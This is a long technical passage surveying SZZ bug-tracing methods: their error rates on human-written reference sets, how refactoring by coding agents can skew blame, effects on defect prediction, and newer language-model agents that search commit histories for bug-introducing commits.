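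Researchers have tried two ways of tracing a fix that only adds lines. One is to run blame on the whole block of code around the new lines. Rezk and colleagues instead propose finding where else the program uses the variables in the new lines, and running blame there. For Dana's fix, that means the lines containing `age`. They checked the results by hand and judged that 75% of the commits their method returned could have caused the bug, compared with 36% for the block method. The results of both methods are guesses, so a study that uses either should report those traces separately from the rest.

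### Bugs introduced elsewhere, or by no commit

SZZ also fails when the repair and the fault are in different places. Suppose the museum's web form rejects ages that aren't numbers, but an agent rewrites the form and leaves out that check. The ticket program starts to crash, and Dana edits Chloe's line there so that it can handle such ages. SZZ traces only the lines that Dana changed, so it returns Chloe's commit and misses the agent's.

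This is a particular risk with non-functional bugs, which affect qualities such as speed or security rather than what the program is supposed to do. A programmer may speed up a slow program by changing a setting far from the slow code, or block an attack without changing the code that contains the weakness. *An empirical study on the use of SZZ for identifying inducing changes* (Quach, Lamothe and colleagues, 2021) ran MA-SZZ on 123 non-functional bugs in Java and Python projects. Only 79 of the 376 commits it returned (21%) had introduced the bug. For functional bugs in four of the projects, the figure was 68 of 177 (38%).

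The gap may be smaller than it looks. Quach and colleagues ruled out 217 of the 376 commits because they lay outside the method or class named in the bug's description, but a bug with a distant cause would originate outside it. Their data also included only five security bugs with candidates inside the named method or class, too few to show how SZZ performs on vulnerabilities. Refactoring noise was rare in this set, since only seven of the 80 wrong commits they rejected by hand had touched code that was already faulty. One commit, with the message "String formatting", changed only how the program assembled a piece of text.

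Some bugs have no introducing commit. In *How Bugs Are Born*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues studied 116 bugs in the search engine ElasticSearch and in Nova, which manages virtual machines. They call a bug "intrinsic" if a change to the project's code introduced it. An "extrinsic" bug comes from something the project's history does not record, such as a new requirement or a change in other software the program relies on.

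ElasticSearch, for example, had a function that downloaded add-ons from GitHub. About seven months after a developer wrote it, GitHub changed the interface the function used, and the downloads stopped working. The fix edited the original lines, so SZZ would attribute the bug to a developer whose code was correct when written. In another case, an installation script gave every item in a settings folder the same access permissions. This worked until the folder had subfolders, which needed different permissions.

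Bisecting doesn't solve this problem. GitHub's old interface is gone, so if a researcher tests old versions of ElasticSearch today, the download fails in every version that contains the function, and the search would end at the commit that first added the function. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues therefore ask whether a version would have failed a perfect test given the requirements and outside software of its time. For old bugs, a researcher usually has to work this out from bug reports and documentation.

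Extrinsic bugs seem to be a minority, at least among fixes that only add lines. Rezk and colleagues judged that 7.6% of such fixes in their sample adapted or improved the program without correcting a fault in it, which they treat as a sign of an extrinsic bug. These bugs could still affect a comparison between human and agent code, because human code is usually older and outside changes have had more time to break it. SZZ would therefore attribute more of these bugs to humans.

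### How much agents refactor

If agents restructure code more often than humans do, tracing will stop at their commits more often. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have conflicting results on whether agents do this, largely because they addressed different questions.

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared pull requests that developers made with the agent Claude Code in early 2025 with ones that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. The researchers read and classified 213 accepted pull requests from the agent and 221 from humans. One pull request could have several purposes:

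| Purpose of the pull request | Claude Code | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Style, such as naming and indentation | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| More than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |

All three differences would make agents look worse in a study that uses plain SZZ. They don't show that the agent tends to refactor, because developers may have given it the tedious cleanup and kept other work for themselves. The reason doesn't affect tracing, because blame stops at a cleanup regardless of who asked for it.

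Agents refactored less than humans when given the same tasks. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions to 128 requests for bug fixes and features in Java projects, none of which asked mainly for refactoring. Of 3,691 agent patches, 21.4% contained refactoring, compared with 36.7% of the 128 human patches. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and humans 1.75. The share of agent patches with refactoring varied by agent program, from 14.7% with OpenHands to 25.9% with SWE-agent. However, the language models were from 2024 and 2025, and the patches came from a benchmark, where many of them failed, so neither the models nor the patches are typical of what projects accept from agents today.

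A third study suggests that agents and humans refactor about equally often. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) found refactoring in 5,789 of 14,998 agent commits to Java projects, or 39%. Niu and colleagues found it in 41% of the commits in their Apache projects, most of which predate coding agents. Both teams detected refactorings with RefactoringMiner, but the projects differ too much for a precise comparison. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the agent commits, so the result is weak evidence about other agents.

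Refactoring is harder to allow for when a commit's message doesn't mention it. Horikawa and colleagues found that 37% of the agents' refactorings were in commits they did not classify as deliberate refactoring. The true share is probably higher, because they counted a refactoring as deliberate if the commit message contained any of 87 patterns, including words as common as "add", "fix" and "change". A commit with the message "Fix crash when age is missing" would therefore count as deliberate refactoring if the agent had also renamed a variable.

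The kind of refactoring also matters, because renaming a variable seldom breaks a program but changes every line where the variable appears, and blame can stop at the rename on any of those lines. Variable renames made up 7.6% of the refactorings in the agents' deliberate refactoring commits, compared with 3.3% in an earlier study of humans.

A few changes are also far larger than average. Tian and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. If a project accepted such a commit, blame could return it as the origin of many bugs that existed before it. Rezk and colleagues note that some researchers discard commits that change more than 10,000 lines or 100 files. That rule would keep the agent from being blamed for the older bugs, but researchers would also miss any bug the agent did introduce in the same commit.

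Rewrites may hide the origin of agents' code sooner than that of humans' code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones and tracked the symbols (named elements of the code) they added. Among symbols later removed, those from agents had lasted a median of 3 days and those from humans 34. Agents' symbols also changed more often (7.3% against 4.1%). If a human or another agent slightly rewrites an agent's faulty line without fixing it, blame will return the rewriter instead of the agent that introduced the fault.

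### How refactoring moves bugs from one record to another

Suppose that agents and humans each introduce 50 bugs, and that someone refactors the faulty line before the fix for 20% of each group's bugs. If agents do 14 of these 20 refactorings and humans do 6, plain SZZ attributes 54 bugs to agents (40 + 14) and 46 to humans (40 + 6). Agents then appear to introduce 17% more bugs than humans, although each group introduced 50.

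A version of RA-SZZ that recognized every refactoring would restore the count to 50 each if no refactoring had introduced a bug. But if five of the agents' 50 bugs came from faulty refactorings of human code, like the one in Spring Boot, RA-SZZ would skip those five commits and attribute the bugs to the humans who wrote the earlier versions. The count would then be 45 for agents and 55 for humans, biasing the study in favor of agents instead.

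Agents' refactorings may not be safe. In Tian and colleagues' data, patches that contained refactoring were less likely to compile, even after controlling for patch size, task difficulty and model. But code that doesn't compile seldom gets into a project, and these patches were no less likely to solve the problem.

Many studies of agents can't use RA-SZZ, because the version of RefactoringMiner that Tian and colleagues used works only on Java. For Python or JavaScript, a researcher can sample the agent and human commits that SZZ returned and check whether each faulty line already had the fault just before the commit. If it did, the trace stopped too early. When a project squashes its pull requests, the individual commits may still be available on GitHub. Bludau and Pretschner's variant, PR-SZZ, matches them to the combined commit on the main branch, which can help a researcher see whether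 the agent's cleanup and the faulty edit were separate steps.

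## How often the traced commit is wrong

To measure how often SZZ is wrong, researchers need to know which commit introduced each fixed bug, from a better source than SZZ. Researchers sometimes run SZZ first and then judge each commit it returned, as Quach and colleagues did with non-functional bugs. That gives precision but not recall, because nobody has looked for the commits that SZZ missed. To get both, they have to find the right commit for each fix independently and then compare it with SZZ's output.

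For years, the researchers who developed an SZZ variant usually also judged whether its results were correct. Rosa and colleagues list the sample sizes: 301 fixes from two projects for AG-SZZ, 174 from three for L-SZZ and R-SZZ, and 365 from ten for RA-SZZ. The researchers who judged the results had not written the code and could easily misunderstand it. *ReDef* (2025), a paper on defect prediction, says that assigning blame is notoriously difficult for outsiders when the commit messages don't explain the cause.

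### Researchers' judgement

Judging carefully which commit introduced a bug takes a lot of work. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues drew 60 random bug reports from each of two projects, Nova and ElasticSearch, and dropped four for reasons such as the bug being hypothetical. For each of the other 116, they used the report, the developers' discussion and the fix to work out what a perfect test would check. They then imagined running that test on earlier and earlier versions of the code, going back from the fix until they reached the earliest commit where it would have failed.

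They identified the bug-introducing commit for 72 bugs and concluded that 17 had none. For the other 27, they could not find the commit or could not tell whether there was one. A reference set made this way leaves out nearly a quarter of the bugs, probably the hardest ones, on which SZZ may also do worst. Some of the remaining answers may also be wrong. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that code written more than two years before the bug report was correct when it was written. But mistakes can go unnoticed for longer than that, and the rule would classify the resulting bugs as ones that no commit introduced.

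They then ran four versions of SZZ on the bugs they had settled, 46 in Nova and 43 in ElasticSearch. They report F1 scores from 0.44 to 0.77, although a few in their tables are as low as 0.42. The best version returned the right commit, alone or among others, for at most 63% of the fixes. Tracing individual words and symbols instead of whole lines left F1 almost unchanged in Nova (0.43 instead of 0.44) and lowered it in ElasticSearch from 0.42 to 0.33.

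### Three error rates from one result

Most of the spread between 0.44 and 0.77 comes from how Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues counted mistakes, since they scored the same output in several ways. In Nova, the original SZZ returned 79 commits for the 46 fixes, and 25 of them were right. By fix, the result looks like this:

| What SZZ returned | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Only the right commit | 17 |
| The right commit and at least one wrong one | 8 |
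| Only wrong commits | 12 |
| Nothing, although a commit had introduced the bug | 9 |

Researchers use the term "false positives" for at least three quantities that one can calculate from this result:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong commits among those SZZ named | 54 of 79 | 68% |
| Fixes for which SZZ named any wrong commit | 20 of 46 | 43% |
| Harmless commits that SZZ named (the false-alarm rate) | 54 of about 52,600 | 0.1% |

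The 68% is one minus precision. The false-alarm rate is tiny because Nova's history has more than 52,600 commits, and nearly all of them never came up when SZZ traced the 46 bugs. Tracing every bug in Nova would raise that rate, but the 54 errors on these 46 bugs would be the same.

Herbold and colleagues reported that only about half of the commits SZZ treats as bug fixes are actually bug fixes. SZZ starts from these commits, and tracing them back to the ones that introduced the bugs adds its own errors. *ReDef* mistakenly cites Herbold and colleagues for the claim that only about half of the commits SZZ identifies as bug-introducing are correct.

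To convert a false-alarm rate into precision, one has to know how common bug-introducing commits are. Take a project with 10,000 commits, of which 5% introduced a bug. Suppose a method has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3%:

- Of the 500 commits that introduced a bug, it names 300.
- Of the 9,500 harmless commits, it names 285.
- Its precision is 300 ÷ 585, or about 51%.

So a method that wrongly accuses only 3 in 100 harmless commits is still wrong about almost half of the commits it names. In general, if *b* is the share of commits that introduce bugs, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate:

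precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 83% in a project where 20% of commits introduced bugs, but 17% in one where only 1% did. So a precision measured in one project doesn't apply to another with a different bug rate, and one measured on human commits doesn't apply to agent commits if the two groups' bug rates differ.

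### Developers' own statements

The person who fixes a bug often knows the code better than any researcher, and sometimes writes down where the bug came from. One commit message in Apache Thrift reads "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d", where e58f75d is the ID of the earlier commit. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle*, searched for such messages among 24 million GitHub commits from March 2011 to January 2021. A language-processing program picked out 4,585 candidates. Two researchers then read each message, which required them to understand what the developer had written but not the code, and the team kept the 2,304 commits that both accepted.

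This set includes only bugs whose origin a developer knew and recorded, which happened in roughly one of every 10,000 commits. Bugs with an obvious origin are probably overrepresented, and bugs that no commit introduced can't appear. The developers may also have found the earlier commit by running blame, in which case they could have made the same mistake as SZZ. Developers on these projects seem fairly careful. Rosa and colleagues inspected 123 of the projects and found automated tests and code review in 95%.

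Since October 2013, Linux kernel developers' standard practice has been to record which commit introduced a bug when they fix it. They add a line to the fix's commit message that starts with "Fixes:" and gives the ID and title of the earlier commit. Reviewers see this line along with the rest of the change. Lyu and colleagues collected 76,046 such fixes up to November 2022, by far the largest of these reference sets.

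The tags are not always right either. Three people examined a sample of 383 tags and found that 81% clearly identified the cause of the bug. They couldn't decide about another 7% because they lacked kernel expertise. Most of the rest named a related commit that wasn't the direct cause, such as the one that first added the function where the bug later appeared. Some SZZ answers that were counted as wrong may therefore be correct. The set also covers only one project, written mostly in C, with an unusually strict review process.

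### How the variants score

Both teams tested the same main variants. Rosa and colleagues used the 1,258 fixes in their set that were written in eight common programming languages. The scores below are for SZZ without its check against the bug report's date, because Lyu and colleagues had no bug reports.

| Variant | Rosa: precision | Rosa: recall | Rosa: F1 | Linux: precision | Linux: recall | Linux: F1 |
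|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| L-SZZ | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| R-SZZ | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

On either set, about 60% of the commits that the original SZZ names are wrong. In a project where 5% of commits introduce bugs, its scores on Rosa and colleagues' set would mean that it wrongly blames about 6% of the other commits. The filters for comments, formatting and merges in AG-SZZ and MA-SZZ make little difference. The refactoring-aware RA-SZZ reached an F1 of only 0.31, but Rosa and colleagues had just 81 Java fixes to test it on.

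R-SZZ, which keeps only the newest candidate, has the best F1 on both sets, though on Linux it beats the original algorithm by only 0.02. It benefits because 96% of the Linux fixes list a single bug-introducing commit, so a method that returns several loses precision.

R-SZZ also does worse than the original SZZ on two other sets that Rosa and colleagues cite. One contains 1,586 fixes that Mozilla's developers annotated, starting from bug reports. On that set, the original SZZ had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.47, compared with 0.50 and 0.39 for R-SZZ. On Bludau and Pretschner's 300 fixes, R-SZZ had a recall of 0.17, compared with 0.62 for the original. Rosa's ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing a variant for a new project.

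One proposed explanation for the lower scores at Mozilla can be only partly right. The proposal is that Rosa and colleagues' set has no fixes that only add lines and no bugs with outside causes, but when Lyu and colleagues checked 1,084 fixes from the set's first version, 96 of them (9%) only added lines. In the Linux set, 17.5% of fixes only added lines, more than twice the median that Rezk and colleagues found in Apache projects.

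Checking the date of the bug report raised R-SZZ's precision only from 0.63 to 0.66 on the 119 fixes whose report had a known date. The gain was larger on the full set of 1,258 fixes, from 0.66 to 0.73, but for the fixes without a known date, Rosa and colleagues assumed that the bug was reported one minute after a developer introduced it. That assumption lets the check discard nearly every later commit.

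The choice of program can matter more than the choice of variant. SZZ Unleashed, a public tool, had a precision of 0.09. It named 72 commits for three of the fixes, and only three of those commits were right. When Rosa and colleagues ignored every fix for which it had named more than 20 commits, its precision rose to 0.17. A few such fixes could account for much of the result in a study that adds up all the commits a tool returns.

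### The limit of tracing by lines

Combining the variants helps little, because they mostly fail on the same fixes. The six programs that Lyu and colleagues ran on Linux together found 59% of the bug-introducing commits, hardly more than the original SZZ found alone. Rosa and colleagues calculated the result of always choosing the best variant for each fix, which is impossible in practice. On their 397 fixes in C, even this reached an F1 of only 0.71.

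Lyu and colleagues worked out where the right commit was for each Linux fix:

| Result of the original SZZ, or where the missed commit was | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| SZZ found every bug-introducing commit | 57.7% |
| SZZ found some but not all | 1.3% |
| Further back in the history of a line the fix edited | 4.1% |
| Elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.6% |
| Elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.2% |
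| In another file | 7.2% |
| Not traceable because the fix only adds lines | 17.5% |
| Not traceable because the bug-introducing commit only deletes lines | 0.5% |

The first three rows add up to 63% of Linux fixes. Any method that traces back the lines a fix edited can find the right commit for at most that share, however well it filters out refactoring and formatting. For the other 37%, the right commit is not in the history of those lines.

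Even 63% would be hard to reach, because a method would have to determine how far back to go. Among the 4.1% of fixes where blame stopped too early, the right commit was one step further back in 1,272 fixes and was the one that created the first version of the line in 1,489. Always going back one more step would find the right commit in those 1,272 fixes but go past it in many of the fixes that blame already gets right.

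A bug's cause may lie in a different file from its fix, as in a kernel bug that Lyu and colleagues describe. A developer changed a constant that several files shared, so each of those files now had to convert its units, but the developer forgot one. The later fix added the conversion to that file, which the bug-introducing commit had never touched.

Looking beyond the edited lines finds more of the right commits, but also many more wrong ones. Rosa and colleagues tried two extensions of MA-SZZ on the C fixes:

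| Method | Commits named | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-SZZ | 688 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Also traces lines that share a variable with the added ones | 883 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Also traces the whole block around the added lines | 4,575 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

In the Linux data, commits that only delete lines make up 5.3% of all kernel commits but only 0.7% of the commits that introduced a bug. SZZ therefore seems to miss few bugs because of them, at least when humans write the code.

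### Reference sets from before coding agents

All of these scores describe code that people wrote, perhaps with some help from completion tools. The Nova reports date from 2015 and the ElasticSearch reports from 2013 to 2016. Rosa and colleagues' set ends in January 2021 and the Linux set in November 2022, before coding agents were in common use. None of these evaluations includes a reference set of agent commits, so none provides an error rate for tracing bugs in agents' code. That rate could be higher or lower than the rate for people's code, depending for example on how often agents forget a check or rewrite each other's lines.

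Researchers could use Linux's "Fixes:" tags to measure how often SZZ picks the wrong commit when an agent introduced the bug. Kernel developers have added 11,000 to 13,000 tagged fixes a year since 2019, and some recent ones may name an agent's commit as the cause. Researchers would need to check who wrote each tag, because an agent that fixed the bug may have filled in the tag by running blame. SZZ also relies on blame, so its agreement with such a tag wouldn't show that it had found the right commit.

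### What wrong labels do to defect prediction

Much of SZZ's output is used for defect prediction. A program learns from past commits, each labeled as bug-introducing or harmless, and estimates which new commits are risky so that reviewers can look at those first. Herbold and colleagues found 15 public datasets for defect prediction in 2019, eight of which relied on SZZ for at least some of their labels.

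Wrong labels can harm both the training and the testing of a program that predicts which files are defective. Herbold and colleagues found no significant effect from wrong labels in the training data, but wrong labels in the test data could change the results considerably. In their example, 25 of 100 files are defective, but a faulty labeling method marks 50 as defective. A useless program that flags every file has a true precision of 0.25, but measured against the faulty labels its precision appears to be 0.5, and its F1 rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

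Fan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction*, looked at the training side in more detail. They labeled 126,526 commits from ten Apache projects with four SZZ variants and trained prediction programs on each set of labels. The results were mixed:

- Labels from the original SZZ and MA-SZZ did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Labels from AG-SZZ, which missed about 30% of the bug-introducing commits on average, reduced it by 1% to 5%.
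- With labels from the original SZZ, reviewers would waste 9% to 10% more effort, measured in lines of code, on harmless commits. The original SZZ tends to label large commits as bug-introducing, and the program learns to flag large ones too.
- The number of files a commit changed was the best predictor of a bug whichever labels the program had learned from. The second- and third-best predictors often depended on the labels.

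Fan and colleagues may have underestimated these effects, because they had no reference answers from people. They treated RA-SZZ's labels as correct, both when testing the programs and when finding that up to 44% of the original SZZ's "bug-introducing" commits were false positives. This design can't detect a mistake that all four variants make, and the Linux results suggest that SZZ variants share most of their mistakes. The finding about the second- and third-best predictors is still a warning for research on the causes of bugs, because changing the labels changed which causes seemed important.

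A newer study, *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), built 28 training sets from the history of Linux and the encryption library OpenSSL, using different methods of choosing vulnerability fixes and tracing them. It tested the programs trained on these sets against the same curated set of commits. The labels varied greatly with the method. For one OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2024-4741, the original SZZ and V-SZZ traced the same fix to different commits.

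No method was best for every task. The most reliable labels for predicting which commits were risky, and for ranking them, came from using V-SZZ to trace fixes that people had chosen. This combination did significantly better than 11 of the 15 alternatives. The best labels for finding risky lines within a commit came from using a language model to help trace fixes chosen by strict automatic rules. That combination beat 7 of the 15. Labels that are good enough for ranking commits may therefore be too inaccurate to identify the faulty line or its author.

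In *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to remove wrong labels before training. They trained one model on part of their data, used it to estimate how trustworthy the labels in the rest were, and filtered out the doubtful ones. They then trained a second model, BIC-Hunter, to rank the lines that a fix had deleted by how likely each was to contain the cause. BIC-Hunter scored 0.827 for ranking the right line first, 1.7% to 6.2% better than rival methods. This score isn't comparable with the F1 scores for SZZ, because BIC-Hunter has no deleted lines to rank when a fix only adds lines. The filter may also discard correct labels for unusual bugs, because a model trained on ordinary bugs would rate those labels least trustworthy.

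## Tracing with language-model agents

For more than a third of Linux fixes, line tracing can't reach the commit that introduced the bug. A developer investigating such a bug would read the description of the problem and look elsewhere in the code. Since 2025, researchers have built tracing methods that use language models to do something similar. The first of these chose mainly among commits that git blame returned, but the agents of 2026 search much more of the history and are considerably more accurate.

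### A model that checks blame's candidates

*LLM4SZZ* describes a method of the same name from April 2025. A language model first summarizes the cause of the bug and discards unrelated files. The program then tests the model's understanding of the bug by checking whether it can identify the faulty version when given the code before and after the fix.

If the model passes the test, the program runs blame on the lines the model flags as faulty, which may include lines the fix didn't change. It goes through the resulting commits from newest to oldest, and the model judges whether the bug was present before and after each one. The program returns the first commit it reaches where the model judges that the bug was absent before and present after. If the model fails the test, or no commit meets that condition, the model ranks the suspicious lines, and the program runs blame on the top ones and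 returns the newest commit found.

One Linux fix added a lock around a loop, because other parts of the kernel could change a list while the loop was reading it. Blame returned two commits. The newer one had only changed a logging call, and the bug was present before and after it, so LLM4SZZ correctly chose the older one.

This check helps only if the right commit is among the candidates. In the museum example where an agent put spaces around the comparison signs, blame on line 8 returns only the agent's commit. The model could detect that the fault existed before that commit, but with no other candidate, the program would fall back on ranking and return the agent's commit.

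On 1,500 Linux fixes, LLM4SZZ reached an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the original SZZ. Its developers examined 50 failures and found that in 27 of them, tracing every line given to the model would still not have found the right commit. A stronger model therefore makes little difference. When Risse and Böhme replaced the small model GPT-4o-mini with Claude Opus 4.5, F1 on their sample of 200 Linux fixes rose only from 0.64 to 0.65.

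### SZZ-Agent and its simpler version

Risse and Böhme built SZZ-Agent to search beyond the commits that blame returns. An agent first reads the fix and those commits, and picks one of the commits or none. If it picks none, or blame returned nothing, the program searches the history of every file the fix touched. This search resembles bisecting, except that the agent reads the code at the halfway commit instead of running a test. Once about 30 commits remain, the agent chooses among them directly.

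Risse and Böhme varied that last number and found that the halving was unnecessary. The agent did at least as well when it chose from the whole list at once, at half the cost. They therefore built Simple-SZZ-Agent, which uses neither blame nor halving. It collects every commit that changed any of the fix's files, and the agent searches this collection with ordinary tools for reading files and finding text.

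They compared both versions with the older methods on samples from the reference sets. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ (2005) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Best of six variants from 2006 to 2022 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| LLM4SZZ (2025) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SZZ-Agent (2026) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
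| Simple-SZZ-Agent (2026) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The six variants are AG-SZZ, L-SZZ, R-SZZ, MA-SZZ, RA-SZZ and V-SZZ. Only R-SZZ beat the 2005 algorithm on any of the four sets, and it did so only on the C projects from GitHub.

Some of these scores look better than those in other papers because Risse and Böhme average over fixes, while most other papers pool all the commits a method returns. On the Java fixes from GitHub, the original SZZ has a recall of 0.68 in both their paper and *LLM4SZZ*, but its precision is 0.48 in their paper and 0.29 in *LLM4SZZ*. Pooling gives more weight to fixes for which SZZ returns many commits.

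The models might have seen the older fixes, including the developers' "Fixes:" tags, during training. Risse and Böhme therefore also ran tests on 100 Linux fixes from September 2025 to January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The simple agent scored 0.82 with Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, so memorized answers can't explain its success. The best setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in OpenHands, scored 0.86. That difference is about four fixes, which is weak evidence that one setup is better. OpenHands also used over three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

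### Finding the origin of a missing check

One of the recent fixes added three lines to Linux's networking code and removed none, which makes it a ghost commit for SZZ. The new lines check for a missing value related to the function `smc_ib_is_sg_need_sync`. The agent took the function's name from the commit message, searched the collected commits for it and found the one that introduced the function.

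The agent works in much the same way when a fix does remove lines. It picks a short piece of text, typically about 20 characters, and searches for it. Of its searches, 48% used text from the lines the fix removed and 44% used text from the commit message. On average, it made fewer than three searches and opened about ten files per fix. This explains why long histories had little effect on F1, which stayed above 0.80 with up to 1,000 candidate commits and fell to 0.72 only beyond that.

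### Thirteen wrong answers in a hundred

Risse and Böhme examined the simple agent's mistakes on the 100 recent fixes by hand. It had found the right commit for 87, the same number as their best configuration. The other 13 went wrong for different reasons:

| Reason | Fixes |
|---|---|
| The right commit had changed none of the fix's files | 4 |
| The agent confused a later change to the faulty code with its origin | 3 |
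| The agent chose a commit within three places of the right one | 2 |
| The reference label itself was questionable | 3 |
| The code was too complex for the researchers to judge | 1 |

The first problem affects from 5.5% of fixes in the Linux sample to 13.2% in the Apache set. In the museum example where an agent left a check out of the web form and Dana repaired the ticket program, Simple-SZZ-Agent would collect only the ticket program's history, so it could not find the agent's commit. The older methods almost always fail on such fixes too, with an F1 of at most 0.10.

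### AgentSZZ and the knowledge graph

Several of the people who compiled the Linux reference set also built an agent, described in *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). It has five tools, which show a commit, run blame, search the history for a piece of text, follow the history of one function, and search the code as it stood at a given commit. The agent's instructions recommend starting with blame. If blame leads to a refactoring commit, the agent should run blame again on the version before it. If blame doesn't help, as with many ghost commits and bugs from other files, the agent can use the broader searches.

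AgentSZZ scored 0.75 on 1,500 Linux fixes and LLM4SZZ scored 0.59, both using the small model GPT-5-mini. AgentSZZ can also search files that the fix didn't change. When the bug came from a change to one of those files, AgentSZZ found the right commit 37% of the time and LLM4SZZ 14%. For fixes that only add lines, the figures were 64% and 41%.

The agent's mistakes are hard to spot. Lyu and colleagues examined 50 of them, and in 35 the agent had chosen a plausible, related commit instead of the one that introduced the bug. It had reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so a study can't rely on the agent's confidence to filter out wrong traces.

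The similarly named AgenticSZZ organizes the history before the search begins. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSZZ*, first worked out where the right commits lay for 2,102 fixes:

| Position of the right commit | Share |
|---|---|
| Among the commits that blame returned | 57% |
| Older than those commits | 10% |
| Newer than those commits, but before the fix | 18% |
| Nothing to blame, because the fix only adds lines | 14% |
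| On a parallel branch | 1% |

When the blame result is doubtful, variants such as RA-SZZ continue to earlier changes, which for these 18% of bugs leads away from the right commit. For example, a line written correctly in 2022 might have started failing in 2024 because someone else changed a setting.

AgenticSZZ builds a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, to record which files and functions each commit changed. It then ranks the commits and shows an agent the top 20. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, it scored 0.68 on Linux and 0.78 on GitHub projects. On Apache projects it scored 0.47, no better than LLM4SZZ. The agent followed links in the graph for only about one in five fixes, so the longer list of candidates probably helped more than the links.

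Shi and colleagues also found that a wide search helps only with a capable model. With a stronger version of DeepSeek, AgenticSZZ's overall F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.75, while LLM4SZZ's stayed at about 0.57. With each of three smaller models, AgenticSZZ did worse than a simple blame rule on the GitHub and Apache sets.

### An agent without search instructions

In October 2026, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, removed most of the remaining guidance. They gave Claude Code a project's history up to the fix and a short request to find the commit that introduced the bug. They tested it on 79 Java fixes from Rosa and colleagues' set, and ran the competing language-model methods with the same model, Claude Sonnet 5:

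| Method | F1 | Seconds per fix | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.39 | – | – |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.61 | 52 | $0.09 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.64 | 113 | $0.45 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.69 | 33 | $0.14 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.70 | 81 | $0.27 |
| Claude Code without search instructions | 0.77 | 50 | $0.17 |

In about 80% of runs, Claude Code looked through the history first and then opened individual commits. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `git blame`. The more restricted methods often failed because their lists of commits did not include the right one. Kondo and colleagues also had to change Simple-SZZ-Agent, because the published program stopped whenever the right commit was missing from its collection, a check that requires the reference answers. In real use, the program would continue and might name the wrong commit.

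All these studies found that agents beat LLM4SZZ overall, mainly because they search beyond blame. The studies differ on how much guidance an agent needs. Lyu and colleagues tested a general-purpose agent, mini-SWE-agent, which found at most 16% of the right commits in any set. Most of the commits it named were correct, so its main problem was failing to reach an answer. It ran on GPT-5-mini with a limit of five minutes per fix. The stronger model in the October study probably explains much of the difference, which would fit Shi and colleagues' results with small models.

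When Lyu and colleagues took away their agent's special tools, it had no access to the repository, and its F1 on Linux fell to 0.16. They call the tools indispensable because of this drop, but it shows only that an agent needs some way to see the history.

### What a large study would cost

The choice of model affects the cost more than the choice of method. AgentSZZ costs less than a cent per fix with GPT-5-mini and 14 cents with Sonnet 5. Risse and Böhme ran the simple agent with MiniMax-M2.5 for 4 cents per fix and got an F1 of 0.79 on the recent Linux fixes. Their best configuration scored 0.07 higher but cost 38 cents per fix. A study of 10,000 fixes would therefore cost about $400 with MiniMax-M2.5 and $3,800 with the best configuration.

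Costs measured with one model may not hold for another. Shi and colleagues report that AgenticSZZ costs half a cent or less per fix with DeepSeek-V3.2. Kondo and colleagues allowed up to $5 per run but dropped AgenticSZZ from their comparison after it hit resource limits on two of the first three bugs.

### Informative messages and easier projects

Linux developers write detailed commit messages, which may help an agent. On the recent Linux fixes, Risse and Böhme withheld parts of the fix from SZZ-Agent:

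| What the agent could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| Message and diff | 0.81 |
| Message only | 0.77 |
| Diff only | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.48 |

Even without the message, the agent did much better than the original SZZ, which scored 0.56. Kondo and colleagues then deleted every commit message in the repositories. Claude Code's F1 fell only from 0.77 to 0.75, which was not a statistically significant difference, though it ran a third more commands and cost 20% more. So agents can work with poor commit messages, at least when the code contains enough clues.

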